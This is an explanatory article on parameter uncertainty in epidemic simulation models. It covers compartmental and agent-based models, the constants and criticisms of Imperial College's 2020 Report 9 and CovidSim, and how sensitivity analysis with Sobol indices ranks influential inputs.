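# Parameter uncertainty in large epidemic simulation models

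## How an epidemic simulator turns input numbers into projections

An epidemic simulation model is a computer program that estimates how an infection could spread through a population, how many people would fall ill or die, and what a measure such as closing schools might change. Running one requires parameters, which are input numbers such as the length of the latent period (the time between catching an infection and becoming infectious) or the share of infected people who die. A simple model needs three or four parameters, while CovidSim, the program behind Imperial College London's COVID-19 projections of March 2020, takes 940. Researchers have measured some of these numbers well, others badly, and many not at all. The resulting uncertainty about the inputs is called parameter uncertainty, and it makes the model's results uncertain too.

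Governments tend to want projections early in an outbreak, when the input numbers are most uncertain. How much a wrong input distorts the projections depends on how the program uses it.

Most later epidemic models build on a mathematical theory that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. In *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) complain that later authors often credit the 1927 paper with only the simplest such model, when its equation covers a huge family of them. This generality is useful because one result about the final size of an epidemic holds whatever the timing of the illness.

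### Counting people in compartments

A compartmental model tracks only the number of people in each state. In the SEIR version everyone is susceptible (S), exposed (E, meaning infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I) or recovered (R, an unlucky choice of letter, since it also stands for the reproduction number). D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models*, give the equations for the daily flows between these states in a population of N people:

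dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of potentially infectious contacts that one infectious person makes per day, 1/σ is the average latent period and 1/γ is the average infectious period. In a population of one million with 100 infectious people, a β of 0.48 and an infectious period of five days, the infectious people cause about 48 new infections a day, while about 20 of them recover. If half the population is already immune, they cause about 24 new infections a day. The program repeats this calculation in small time steps until the epidemic ends because too few people are left to infect.

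The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and no measures are in place. In this model it equals β/γ, which is 2.4 in the example. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average at a given moment, with existing immunity, behaviour and measures. The epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. In *An Economist's Guide to Epidemiology Models of Infectious Disease*, Avery, Bossert and colleagues describe R0 as combining the pathogen's biology with the number of contacts people have in ordinary life, which is why it can differ between a village and a city.

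The speed of an epidemic depends on both R0 and the generation time, which is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. With an R0 of 2.4, infections grow much faster if the generation time is three days than if it is thirty. Early in an epidemic, health authorities can observe the growth rate, the proportional increase in infections per day, and modellers have to work back from it to R0.

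The modeller projects deaths by multiplying infections by the infection fatality rate (IFR), the share of all infected people who die, including those never diagnosed. The case fatality rate divides deaths by diagnosed cases only, so it is usually higher. If 1,000 people catch a disease, doctors diagnose 500 of them and nine die, the IFR is 0.9% and the case fatality rate is 1.8%. Using the case fatality rate in place of the IFR would double the projected deaths.

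### Following each person separately

An individual-based model, also called an agent-based model, simulates people one by one instead of grouping them into compartments. It is the less common type. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 419 recent models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria and classed 74% as compartmental and 20% as individual-based. But individual-based models produced some of the best-known COVID-19 projections, including those for Great Britain and the United States in Imperial College's *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020).

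An epidemic simulator starts with an artificial population. Ferguson and colleagues spread simulated people over a map of population density, used census data for their ages and household sizes, built schools from data on class sizes and staffing, and placed workplaces to match real commuting distances. *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source program that does something similar. One of its options picks a household's size and the age of a reference person in it, then fills in the other members from tables of who tends to live with whom. Each simulated person then has a list of contacts at home, at school or work, and in the wider community.

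The program then simulates the epidemic one day at a time. For each contact between an infectious and a susceptible person, it looks up a probability of transmission and draws a random number to decide whether transmission happens. Covasim's default probability is roughly 5% per day for a contact at home, 1% at school or work and 0.5% in the community. At a constant 5% per day, a person living with someone who is infectious for eight days would have about a one-in-three chance of catching the virus. In Covasim, the daily probability varies because some people shed more virus than others and most shed more in the first days.

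Covasim gives each newly infected person a latent period, drawn at random from a distribution averaging about four and a half days, and then a course of illness that depends on age. The probability of death ranges from 0.002% for children under ten to 16% for people over ninety. The total number of deaths is a count of the simulated people who die.

Users simulate control measures by changing the model's numbers. To close schools, they set the transmission probability there to zero or delete the contacts. By default, isolating a diagnosed person cuts their risk of infecting others by 70% at home and 90% elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues note that halving the number of contacts produces almost the same epidemic as halving the risk per contact, but a very different workload for contact tracers. A simple compartmental model has no individual contacts to trace, and people build individual-based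 models in large part to study such differences. However, every school, contact and measure in these models requires its own input numbers.

### Where the numbers come from

Some parameters are based on measurements of the disease being modeled. For example, Covasim's average of 10.7 days from the onset of critical symptoms to death comes from a published analysis of COVID-19 patients.

Modellers obtain some parameter values by calibration, adjusting them until the model's output agrees with observed data. In the review by Dankwa and colleagues, the most common reason for calibrating a parameter (40% of models) was that its value was unknown or ambiguous. Kerr and colleagues calibrated Covasim's overall transmission probability to data from Washington and Oregon, and warn that the result is too low for New York City and may be too high for India's first wave. Calibration also has an identifiability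 problem, because many values of a parameter may fit the data equally well. For example, a rise in reported cases can mean more infection or more testing. Modellers usually deal with this by holding most parameters at published values and fitting only a few, but a fitted value can then compensate for an error in a fixed one and conceal it.

A third source of input numbers is data on other diseases. Ferguson and colleagues assumed twice as many contacts per person in schools as elsewhere because that reproduced the infection rates among children in past influenza pandemics.

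The remaining inputs are assumed. By default, Covasim doubles a critically ill patient's risk of death when intensive care is full, but the user can change this factor. Sometimes the assumed inputs are central to the model. *A theoretical epidemiological investigation into the transmission of respiratory infectious diseases*, a simulation of soldiers eating together, lists assumed values for the spacing of the queue and the number of dishes, which anyone could check by visiting the canteen. It also lists an assumed exposure index of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, a fivefold range that a visit could not settle.

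These categories blur in practice, because a citation in a parameter table may not lead to a measurement. *Mechanistic models for West Nile virus transmission* (de Wit, Dimas Martins and colleagues, 2024) traced the sources of key parameters in 77 papers and found that 62% of the papers cited other models or reviews instead of the original experiments. For the recovery rate, 73% of all citations traced back to a single experimental paper. Expert opinion is also common. *The contribution of community transmission to the burden of hospital-associated pathogens* reviewed 29 models and found that 23 used it for some parameters. Most of the 29 included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each uncertain input changes the output, but only two quantified the uncertainty of the less-known inputs.

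### Kinds of uncertainty

Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's input numbers. An early analysis of the outbreak in Wuhan assumed that infections were growing by 21% to 30% a day and estimated R0 at 5.8, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 7.7. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues replaced that range with another published one, 5% to 16%, and changed nothing else, the estimate fell to 2.3, with an interval of 1.6 to 3.3. The two intervals do not overlap. Each fairly represents the uncertainty within its assumed range of growth rates but leaves out the uncertainty about which range to use.

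Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model. With the original growth rates, the same authors got an R0 of 2.8 from a model with no latent period, 5.5 from the SEIR model and 5.8 from a version with more realistic spreads of latent and infectious periods. Leaving out the latent compartment roughly halved the estimate, a difference as large as those in most disputes over parameters.

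Scenario uncertainty is about the conditions and policies under which the model runs. A projection for next month contains a guess about next month's rules, and about whether people will obey them. One evaluation of Covasim, *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, found that its forecasts were less accurate when governments kept changing the rules unexpectedly. (D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues file this under structural uncertainty. Keeping it separate is more useful, because a wrong guess about policy says nothing against the model.)

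Random variation between runs is distinct from parameter uncertainty. Two runs of an individual-based model with identical inputs give different epidemics because the random draws differ. In the simplest models, an outbreak that starts from one case with an R0 of 2.4 has about a 40% chance of dying out early by chance alone. Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, mention the common objection that a single random run cannot support a reliable conclusion. The usual remedy is to run the program many times, which shows how much results can vary by chance. But repeated runs do not correct an input such as a wrong latent period, because the same error is in every run. A narrow band around a thousand runs with the same inputs can therefore look much more reassuring than it should.

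### An epidemic that nobody controls

Two small calculations show how differently the same parameters can behave.

Suppose first that nobody changes their behaviour and no government acts. Let z be the share of the population that has caught the infection by the end. Each of those people made, on average, R0 contacts that would infect a susceptible person. If the contacts fall at random, the average member of the population was on the receiving end of R0·z of them. Avery and colleagues give the intuition for the next step: the number of such contacts a person receives follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·z). People who receive none are the ones who escape, so

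z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

This is the final-size equation. It has no tidy solution, but repeated substitution works. With R0 at 2.4, a first guess of 0.90 on the right-hand side gives 0.885, putting that back in gives 0.880, and the numbers settle at about 0.88. Multiplying z by the population and the IFR gives the deaths. For a country of 65 million, roughly Great Britain, and for the central value and 95% limits of the IFR that Ferguson and colleagues used:

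| R0 | Share infected | Deaths, IFR 0.4% | Deaths, IFR 0.9% | Deaths, IFR 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 207,000 | 466,000 | 725,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 228,000 | 514,000 | 800,000 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 235,000 | 529,000 | 823,000 |

Raising R0 by 30%, from 2.0 to 2.6, adds only 14% to the deaths, because most people catch the disease either way. Doubling the IFR doubles the deaths. Diekmann and colleagues stress that R0 alone determines the final size of the epidemic, so a longer latent period delays the peak without changing the total number of deaths. The latent period still matters a great deal to a hospital manager who needs to know when the beds will fill.

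The equation wrongly assumes that everyone mixes with everyone, which makes its estimate of infections too high. With R0 at 2.4, it gives 88% of people catching the virus, while Ferguson and colleagues projected 81%. Avery and colleagues explain that when groups differ in their contacts, infection spreads quickly through the groups with the most contacts and then slows, which usually leaves more people uninfected. Changing R0 also has a larger effect in the detailed model. Without any measures, Ferguson and colleagues' projected deaths rose by a third, from 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6. One likely reason is that most deaths are among old people, who have fewer contacts, so the share of them infected can still rise. This effect is still much smaller than that of the uncertainty in the IFR, which changed projected deaths by a factor of three and a half.

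### An epidemic held near the threshold

Now suppose a government intervenes while almost everyone is still susceptible. With R0 at 2.4, measures that cut contacts by 55% reduce R to 2.4 × 0.45 = 1.08, and a 65% cut reduces it to 0.84. If there are 1,000 new infections in the current generation, then ten generations later (about nine weeks at the 6.5-day generation time in Report 9) the weaker cut gives 1,000 × 1.08¹⁰, or about 2,160 new infections per generation, and the stronger one gives about 175. A difference of ten percentage points in public compliance therefore changes the projection twelvefold, and nobody can predict compliance to within ten points.

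R0 now matters just as much. If the cut in contacts stays at 60% and R0 is 2.0, 2.4 or 2.6 as before, R is 0.80, 0.96 or 1.04, and the 1,000 infections become roughly 110, 660 or 1,480. New infections vary almost fourteenfold across the same range of R0 that changed deaths by 14% in the uncontrolled epidemic.

Compounding would produce those ratios at any level of R, but the total number of infections is especially sensitive to R when R is near 1. Below 1, each infection starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R) cases, counting itself, which is five cases when R is 0.8, ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. Above 1, if the measures stayed in place permanently, the final-size equation would apply with R in place of R0. Raising R from 1.1 to 1.2 would then increase the share infected from 18% to 31%, whereas raising it from 2.4 to 2.6, a similar proportional increase, would increase the share only from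 88% to 90%. Which parameter matters most therefore depends on what the model is for and how close to 1 its R will be.

Much the same arithmetic applies to a case from Seattle. In November 2020, Kerr and colleagues used Covasim to assess new restrictions there, such as limits on indoor dining, which they expected to reduce transmission by 15%. They estimated that without the restrictions, daily infections at the end of the year would have been about three times as high. The effect is this large because the reduction compounds over roughly six weeks, or about seven generations of infection, and 0.85⁷ is 0.32. The model also correctly projected that the restrictions would stop the rise in cases, which a 15% reduction could do only because R was not far above 1 beforehand.

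Report 9's projections for a suppressed epidemic are also sensitive to R0. One scenario combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and school closure, with the last two switched on whenever intensive care units reported more than 60 new cases in a week. Projected deaths over two years more than doubled, from 5,600 at an R0 of 2.0 to 12,000 at 2.6, while deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic rose by a third. The suppressed death figures understate the effect of R0, because a faster-spreading virus also triggers the restrictions more often. Social distancing was in force for 58% of the time at the lower R0 and 85% at the higher. If R0 had been set at 2.0 but was really 2.6, restrictions would have lasted roughly six months longer than projected.

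## Where the constants in Imperial College's Report 9 came from

Imperial College published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. Ferguson and colleagues projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no measures and people did not change their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. In that scenario, demand for critical care beds would peak at over 30 times the supply. The death totals excluded deaths caused by hospitals being full.

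Report 9 then compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic but let it run its course. The best mitigation package in the report combined three months of case isolation and household quarantine with four months of distancing for people over 70. It would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but still require at least eight times the available critical care beds. Suppression would push R below 1 and keep the epidemic small until a vaccine arrived, possibly 18 months or more later. With R0 at 2.4 and every measure in use, the report projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the restrictions began. It concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

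That day the British prime minister asked people to stop non-essential contact, and the US government tightened its own guidelines. *Policy Implications of Models of the Spread of Coronavirus* (Avery, Bossert and colleagues, 2020) notes that officials in both countries referred to the Imperial study. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, rejects the idea that one model caused the lockdown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, he says that many groups were sending results to the government's advisers.

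### An influenza model with new inputs

Ferguson and other co-authors first used the simulator in 2005 to study how to contain an influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia, and then in 2006 to study mitigation. Report 9 kept the basic structure and replaced many of the numbers. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) reasonably argues that anyone who reuses a model like this has to show that the original parameters still hold for the new disease.

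Some of the constants were doubtful. The Swedish epidemiologist Johan Giesecke told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June 2020 that children do much of the spreading in influenza but apparently not in COVID-19 (*UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Report 9 had assumed that children transmit as much as adults and had kept the doubled contact rate in schools. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh added that influenza models concentrated on schools and did not include care homes.

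Ferguson replied at the same hearing that his was "not specifically a flu model", since it could represent many kinds of places, and that in March he had too little data to include care homes. Nicholas Davies of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine supported him on the model's structure, saying that his own group had built a COVID-19 model from scratch and ended up with something very similar. Davies's evidence is a good answer to the general complaint about influenza, but it doesn't address the omission of care homes, where Ferguson thought about half of Britain's deaths had occurred. Ferguson's team had assumed, in line with government policy, that care homes would be shielded.

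### The main constants

Report 9 takes most of its disease parameters from a few early papers on China. Linton and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied the first known cases, Riou and Althaus estimated how fast the virus spread in Wuhan, and Verity and colleagues estimated its severity. The first three authors on the Verity paper also co-wrote Report 9. The table gives the main constants, with "none" where Ferguson and colleagues cite no source.

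| Constant | Value | Source given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4, varied from 2.0 to 2.6 | Li; Riou and Althaus | Estimated for Wuhan, borrowed for Britain |
| Incubation period | 5.1 days | Linton; Li | Measured in early cases |
| Generation time | 6.5 days | None; it follows from an assumed timing of infectiousness | Assumed |
| IFR | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.4%) | Verity | Estimated from Chinese data, adjusted for Britain |
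| Cases with enough symptoms to isolate | Two-thirds | Verity, for 40–50% of infections going unidentified | Assumed, with loose support |
| Extra infectiousness of symptomatic people | 50% | None | Assumed |
| Hospital patients needing critical care | 30% | Personal communication on early cases | Early clinical reports |
| Critical care patients who die | 50% | Expert clinical opinion | Assumed |
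| Case isolation | 70% comply; contacts outside the home fall 75% | None | Assumed |
| Household quarantine | 50% comply; community contacts fall 75%, home contacts double | None | Assumed |
| Distancing by everyone | Community contacts fall 75%, workplace 25%; home contacts rise 25% | None | Assumed |
| School and university closure | Home contacts of student families rise 50%, community contacts 25% | None | Assumed |

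Report 9 gives sources for most of its numbers about the disease but none for its numbers about behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues describe the behavioural numbers as plausible and mostly pessimistic. They say the model reproduces the effects found in epidemiological studies and contact surveys, but they don't name the studies. Ferguson later said that modellers had to assume how well people would comply because they "did not really have any data" (House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology, *The science of Covid-19*, transcript from 2 June 2020). Other groups were in the same position. Davies told the Commons committee that his group's figure, a 90% drop in contacts outside the home, was "something of a guess" in an analysis that took less than a day.

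A citation doesn't always fully explain where a number came from either. For the IFR, *UK assessments*, a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, gives Verity's estimate for China as 0.66%. Ferguson and colleagues raised it to 0.9% by correcting for uneven infection across age groups and applying the result to Britain's population. At 0.66%, their projection of 510,000 deaths would have been about 374,000. The adjustment is sensible because the risk of death rises steeply with age. Davies also testified in June that British antibody surveys and death counts agreed fairly well with the early estimates from China.

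Another citation looks like a mistake. Ferguson and colleagues assumed hospital stays averaging 10.4 days and described this as in line with general pneumonia admissions, but they cite a paper by Ostermann and colleagues about patients with complicated skin and soft tissue infections. The project behind that paper also studied pneumonia, so Ferguson and colleagues may have cited the wrong one of two similar papers. The length of stay affects the projected demand for beds but not the projected 510,000 deaths.

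### Which projections depend on which constants

None of the behavioural constants affect the projected 510,000 deaths, which depend almost entirely on R0 and the IFR. Criticisms of the compliance figures therefore do not apply to the report's most famous number.

To project demand for critical care, Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital and that 30% of those, or about 1.3% of all infected people, would need critical care for ten days each. They write that planning had until recently assumed half as much demand, and that they had reached their conclusion about mitigation "only in the last few days", after new information from Italy and the UK. Even half that demand would have left hospitals several times over capacity under the best mitigation package, so the higher estimate can't have been the whole reason for the change of strategy. Ferguson and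 colleagues also mention that the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add.

The behavioural constants matter for comparisons between measures, and for the suppression projections, where R is close to 1.

### The economists' objection

Avery and colleagues, most of them economists, argued in April 2020 that the assumed changes in contacts "are never justified" and appear arbitrary. They were responding in part to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, who had said that social distancing and small groups had the biggest impact in the model. They thought this finding came entirely from the assumptions about how much each measure would reduce contacts.

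A rough calculation suggests that they were right about distancing. In Report 9, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. If schools and workplaces each account for half of their third, and we ignore the extra contacts at home, distancing removes 75% of community transmission and 25% of workplace transmission, or about 29% of the total. Closing schools removes 17% but adds 8% back, because community contacts rise by a quarter, so the net reduction is about 8%. But if distancing cut community contacts by only 25%, and closing schools did not increase them at all, distancing would remove about 12% of transmission and school closure 17%. The ranking would reverse, and in March 2020 nobody had the data to rule this out.

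The objection is weaker for mitigation. Distancing for the over-70s reduced modelled deaths so much partly because Ferguson and colleagues used an IFR of 9.3% for people over 80 and 0.03% for people in their twenties, a difference that came from data. Groups using different contact data also agreed to some extent. Ellen Brooks Pollock of the University of Bristol told the Lords committee that four groups had modelled the reopening of schools, with slightly different results but a consistent order of priorities.

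Avery and colleagues would prefer a simpler model in which all the measures together appear as one change in R. Such a model makes the assumption easier to see, but it can't compare closing schools with quarantining households, because that requires a separate number for each.

They also complained that Ferguson and colleagues had called their results robust after varying R0 only from 2.0 to 2.6. Germany's public health institute had collected estimates from 2.4 to 3.3, and Adam Kucharski of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine told the Lords committee that his group had used 1.5 to 4 in early March. Even within the narrow range, one of Report 9's results contradicts its claim that R0 made little difference to the relative effectiveness of policies. When measures start after 100 critical care cases, adding school closure to the best mitigation package raises the reduction in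 peak bed demand from 67% to 69% if R0 is 2.4, but lowers it from 69% to 48% if R0 is 2.2.

Ferguson accepted part of the criticism. He told the Commons committee that "lots more sensitivity analysis" could have been done but that there was no time, with people working at two in the morning. He said the main check on quality was comparing independent models. A later study did vary the program's inputs systematically. Ferguson also told the Lords committee that contacts outside the home had fallen by about 85%, rather than the assumed 75%. He thought the difference was too small to change the conclusions. By the same rough calculation, the extra ten percentage points would lower R by about 0.08 if R0 is 2.4. That would not have changed the choice between mitigation and suppression, but with R close to 1 it could noticeably change how long restrictions had to last.

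### What had to change to match the deaths

The Imperial College COVID-19 response team's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020), dated 25 March, replaced the R0 of 2.4 with values of 2.8 and 3.2, both outside the range in Report 9. The lower value better fit the previous nine days of British deaths and critical care numbers. The team also varied compliance this time. In the "good" scenario, 75% of households complied with quarantine instead of 50%, and distancing cut community contacts by 90%. In the "poor" scenario, distancing cut them by only 66%, and closing schools doubled contacts at home.

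Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), a team outside Imperial, tested the model in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They ran CovidSim, its public version, with input files from Ferguson's team. To reproduce Report 9, they kept its parameters and averaged ten runs per scenario, counting deaths in every wave. Their results were close to the originals but not identical, partly because the public version used a different population dataset. Chance alone changed total deaths by around 5% from run to run and moved the peak by about five days.

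Rice and colleagues then compared the model with what had happened by simulating 91 days of distancing, isolation, quarantine and closures from late March. They set the start of the epidemic so that the simulation had about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, whereas Ferguson and colleagues had only had data on deaths up to 14 March. The best fit came from an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 and an epidemic that began earlier than Report 9 had assumed. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changes to other parameters could also have fitted the data, so the match does not confirm the other constants.

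The correction to the doubling time matters as much as the one to R0. People can die up to three weeks after infection, so modellers working from today's deaths have to estimate how much the epidemic has grown since those people were infected. Ferguson told the Commons committee that in March his team thought infections were doubling every 4.3 days, when at the fastest point they were doubling about every 3.3 days. Over three weeks, infections grow about 30-fold at the slower rate and 80-fold at the faster one, so the same number of deaths would imply nearly three times as many people already infected at the faster rate.

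Ferguson gave a similar explanation when the committee asked about his 25 March estimate that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The official count had passed 40,000 by June. He attributed the difference partly to care homes and partly to infections from abroad. He said border checks had missed perhaps 90% of imported cases, rather than the two-thirds his team had estimated, and 1,500 to 2,000 infections had probably arrived from Italy and Spain before anyone knew how large the epidemics there were.

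### Why closing schools could raise deaths

In Report 9's simulations with R0 at 2.4 and an early start, the best mitigation package reduced deaths by 49%, but adding school and university closure lowered that reduction to 29%, which meant roughly 100,000 more deaths in Great Britain. This result attracted little attention in March.

Rice and colleagues reproduced this and explained it. Without school closures, a single wave passes through the population while the over-70s are keeping their distance, and most of the people it infects are young. With closures, the first wave is much smaller and leaves more people susceptible. A second wave starts among the young when schools reopen, and it is still going a month later when the over-70s return to normal life. A third wave then kills many of them. Rice and colleagues also tested a more obvious explanation, that children kept at home infect their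 older relatives, but raising transmission at home to an extremely high level made almost no difference.

The result depends on lifting the measures on schedule, regardless of the state of the epidemic. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Woolhouse called the scenario probably unrealistic, because governments reimpose measures when cases rise, and Keeling objected that the simulations apply no controls during the second wave. Rice and colleagues state this assumption, and they also assume that no vaccine arrives. Their finding is therefore a warning about closing schools for a fixed period and then reopening them, but weak evidence about keeping them closed until a vaccine is ready.

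Influenza modellers had found something similar. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a review of simulation studies, includes one in which closures could cut deaths by about 17% or raise them by almost 10%, depending on when they began and how long they lasted. Later data have not settled the question for COVID-19. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* covers 74 countries from 2020 to 2022. Its central estimate was that closures reduced deaths in 65 of them, but the evidence was strong enough to rule out an increase in only 20.

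### The separate dispute over the code

Much of the public argument was about the quality of the code. Ferguson had said it was "all in my head, completely undocumented", and Imperial never released the original version. His team worked with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative to recreate it as CovidSim. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, quotes a blog post whose author called the code "horrible" but added that this was to be expected from scientists who are not software specialists.

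Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, then ran the released files and reproduced the results, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. This answered the suspicion that nobody else could get the same numbers. However, *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (2020) found that the archived code was dated later than the reports it was supposed to have produced and did not directly generate some of their graphics.

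*BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* (Scheuber), Imperial's own news report on the re-run, quotes a spokesperson for the team who called the modelling "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". It also quotes Graeme Ackland, one of Rice's co-authors, who said the model had proved "remarkably accurate" with hindsight. The re-run supports the claim of reproducibility well, but it supports the claim of accuracy only after the changes to R0 and the starting date. Rice and colleagues don't count the need for those changes as a failure of the model, since nobody had the right values in early March.

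Chawla points out that Eglen's check was not a review of the simulation's scientific accuracy. A well-written program with a wrong compliance rate will give the same wrong answer every time it is run. Rice and colleagues came across a small example. Report 9 describes its closure policy as shutting three-quarters of universities, but none were closed in the parameter file for the scenario that combined closures with distancing for the over-70s. If the original runs used the same file, repeating them would reproduce the published numbers without revealing that the universities were open.

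## Which of CovidSim's 940 parameters drive its output

Ferguson told Parliament that in March 2020 his team had no time for more sensitivity analysis. A group under Peter Coveney of University College London later did this analysis with Ferguson's support. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) ran the unmodified program thousands of times with different inputs and measured how much the projected deaths changed.

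Three inputs accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation: the latent period, the amount of contact that continues under social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. R0 was fixed within each set of runs and the IFR never varied, so this ranking leaves out two of the most disputed numbers.

### From 940 inputs to 19

Edeling and colleagues counted 940 parameters after merging CovidSim's input files. They counted each item in a list separately, so contact rates by age add one parameter for each age group. The total also includes many numbers that have no effect on a COVID-19 run, such as some vaccination settings.

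The researchers chose 60 inputs to vary, about 6% of the total, using their own judgement and advice from the Imperial team. They sorted these into three groups, covering control measures, the disease, and the places where people meet, and ran three exploratory analyses. Their sampling method adds runs only for inputs that appear to change the result. The main study included the 19 inputs that received extra runs at least once: seven about control measures, five about the disease, and seven about places and contacts.

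The 19 parameters are the most influential of the 60 that the researchers chose to test, though the paper's abstract presents them as the most influential of all 940. The choice of 60 was probably sensible, since the people who built the program know which parameters are inactive, but it was based on judgement, not simulation.

The table shows some of the 19 parameters. The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so parameters measured in days and in percentages can be compared.

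| Input | Report 9 value | Range tested | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | 4.59 days | 3 to 6 days | 0.19 |
| Community contacts under distancing, as a share of normal | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Delay before case isolation | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days | 0.43 |
| Delay before household quarantine | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days | 0.43 |
| Households that comply with quarantine | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.16 |
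| Share of infected people with symptoms | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Infectiousness with symptoms, relative to without | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.19 |
| Contacts in two other types of place under distancing, as a share of normal | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Exponent that adjusts contact rates by age | 1 | 0.25 to 4 | 0.51 |

Many of the Report 9 values are assumptions for which Ferguson and colleagues gave no source. Edeling and colleagues based the ranges on data where they could and on expert opinion elsewhere, and treated every value within a range as equally likely. They acknowledge that the ranges are rough. For household contacts after school closure, they used 20% either side of the default, but say they could equally have used 15%.

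### Why one input at a time is not enough

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input, leaves the others at their usual values and records the result. This works well if the inputs' effects on the output add together, but in an epidemic they tend to multiply.

Suppose a model has two uncertain inputs, the level of contact under distancing and the delay before isolation. Each has two equally likely values, and the model projects these deaths:

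| | Isolation after 1 day | Isolation after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Low contact | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| High contact | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Starting from 10,000 deaths, more contact adds 20,000 and slower isolation adds 10,000. Changing one input at a time would therefore suggest 40,000 deaths when both change, but the model gives 60,000. The relative importance of the inputs also depends on the starting point. From 10,000 deaths, contact looks twice as important as isolation. From 60,000, reducing contact prevents 40,000 deaths and faster isolation prevents 30,000, so the two look much closer in importance.

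A Sobol index avoids the problem by using results from across the whole range of every input. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the output, here deaths, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. The index is close to 1 if that average changes a lot as Xᵢ changes, and close to 0 if it hardly changes.

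In the example, with deaths counted in thousands, the mean is 30 and the four results are 20, 10, 0 and 30 away from it. The average of the squared distances is 350, which is the total variance. Deaths average 15 with low contact and 45 with high contact. Both averages are 15 away from the mean, so the variance due to contact is 15², or 225, and its index is 225/350 = 0.64. Deaths average 20 with fast isolation and 40 with slow isolation, so the variance due to isolation is 100 and its index is 0.29.

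The two indices add up to 0.93. The remaining 0.07 comes from the interaction, the extra deaths that occur only when contact is high and isolation is slow. Researchers sometimes report a total index for each input, which also includes every interaction the input takes part in. Here the total indices would be 0.71 for contact and 0.36 for isolation, which add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

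### Spending runs on the inputs that matter

Sobol indices require results from many combinations of inputs, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A full grid with three values for each of 19 inputs has 3¹⁹ points, or about 1.16 billion. At one minute per run, a single computer would take about 2,200 years. A grid with only two values for each of the original 60 inputs has more than a billion billion points.

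A sparse grid omits most of the combinations in which many inputs change at once, but it can still take a lot of computation. In *VECMAtk*, Groen, Arabnejad and colleagues (2020) used a sparse grid with 15,121 runs to study just six inputs of another epidemic simulator.

Edeling and colleagues used dimension-adaptive sampling, which assumes that only a few inputs matter much. The method starts with one run in which every input is in the middle of its range, then moves the inputs one by one toward the ends of their ranges. After each new run, it compares the result with the prediction of a polynomial, a simple formula that approximates the earlier runs. A large gap means that the formula is missing something important about that input.

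The method keeps the new runs for the input with the largest average gap, updates the formula and repeats the search until the available runs are used up. An input that has already been selected can receive finer sampling, and two selected inputs can vary together. Inputs that seem to have little effect stay near the middle of their ranges and use few runs. The researchers then calculate the Sobol indices from the final formula, which takes almost no computing time.

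For roughly its first 50 rounds on CovidSim, the method sampled combinations of the important inputs before it sampled any one of them more finely. Latin hypercube sampling, a common alternative, spreads its runs evenly over the ranges of all the inputs, whether or not they matter.

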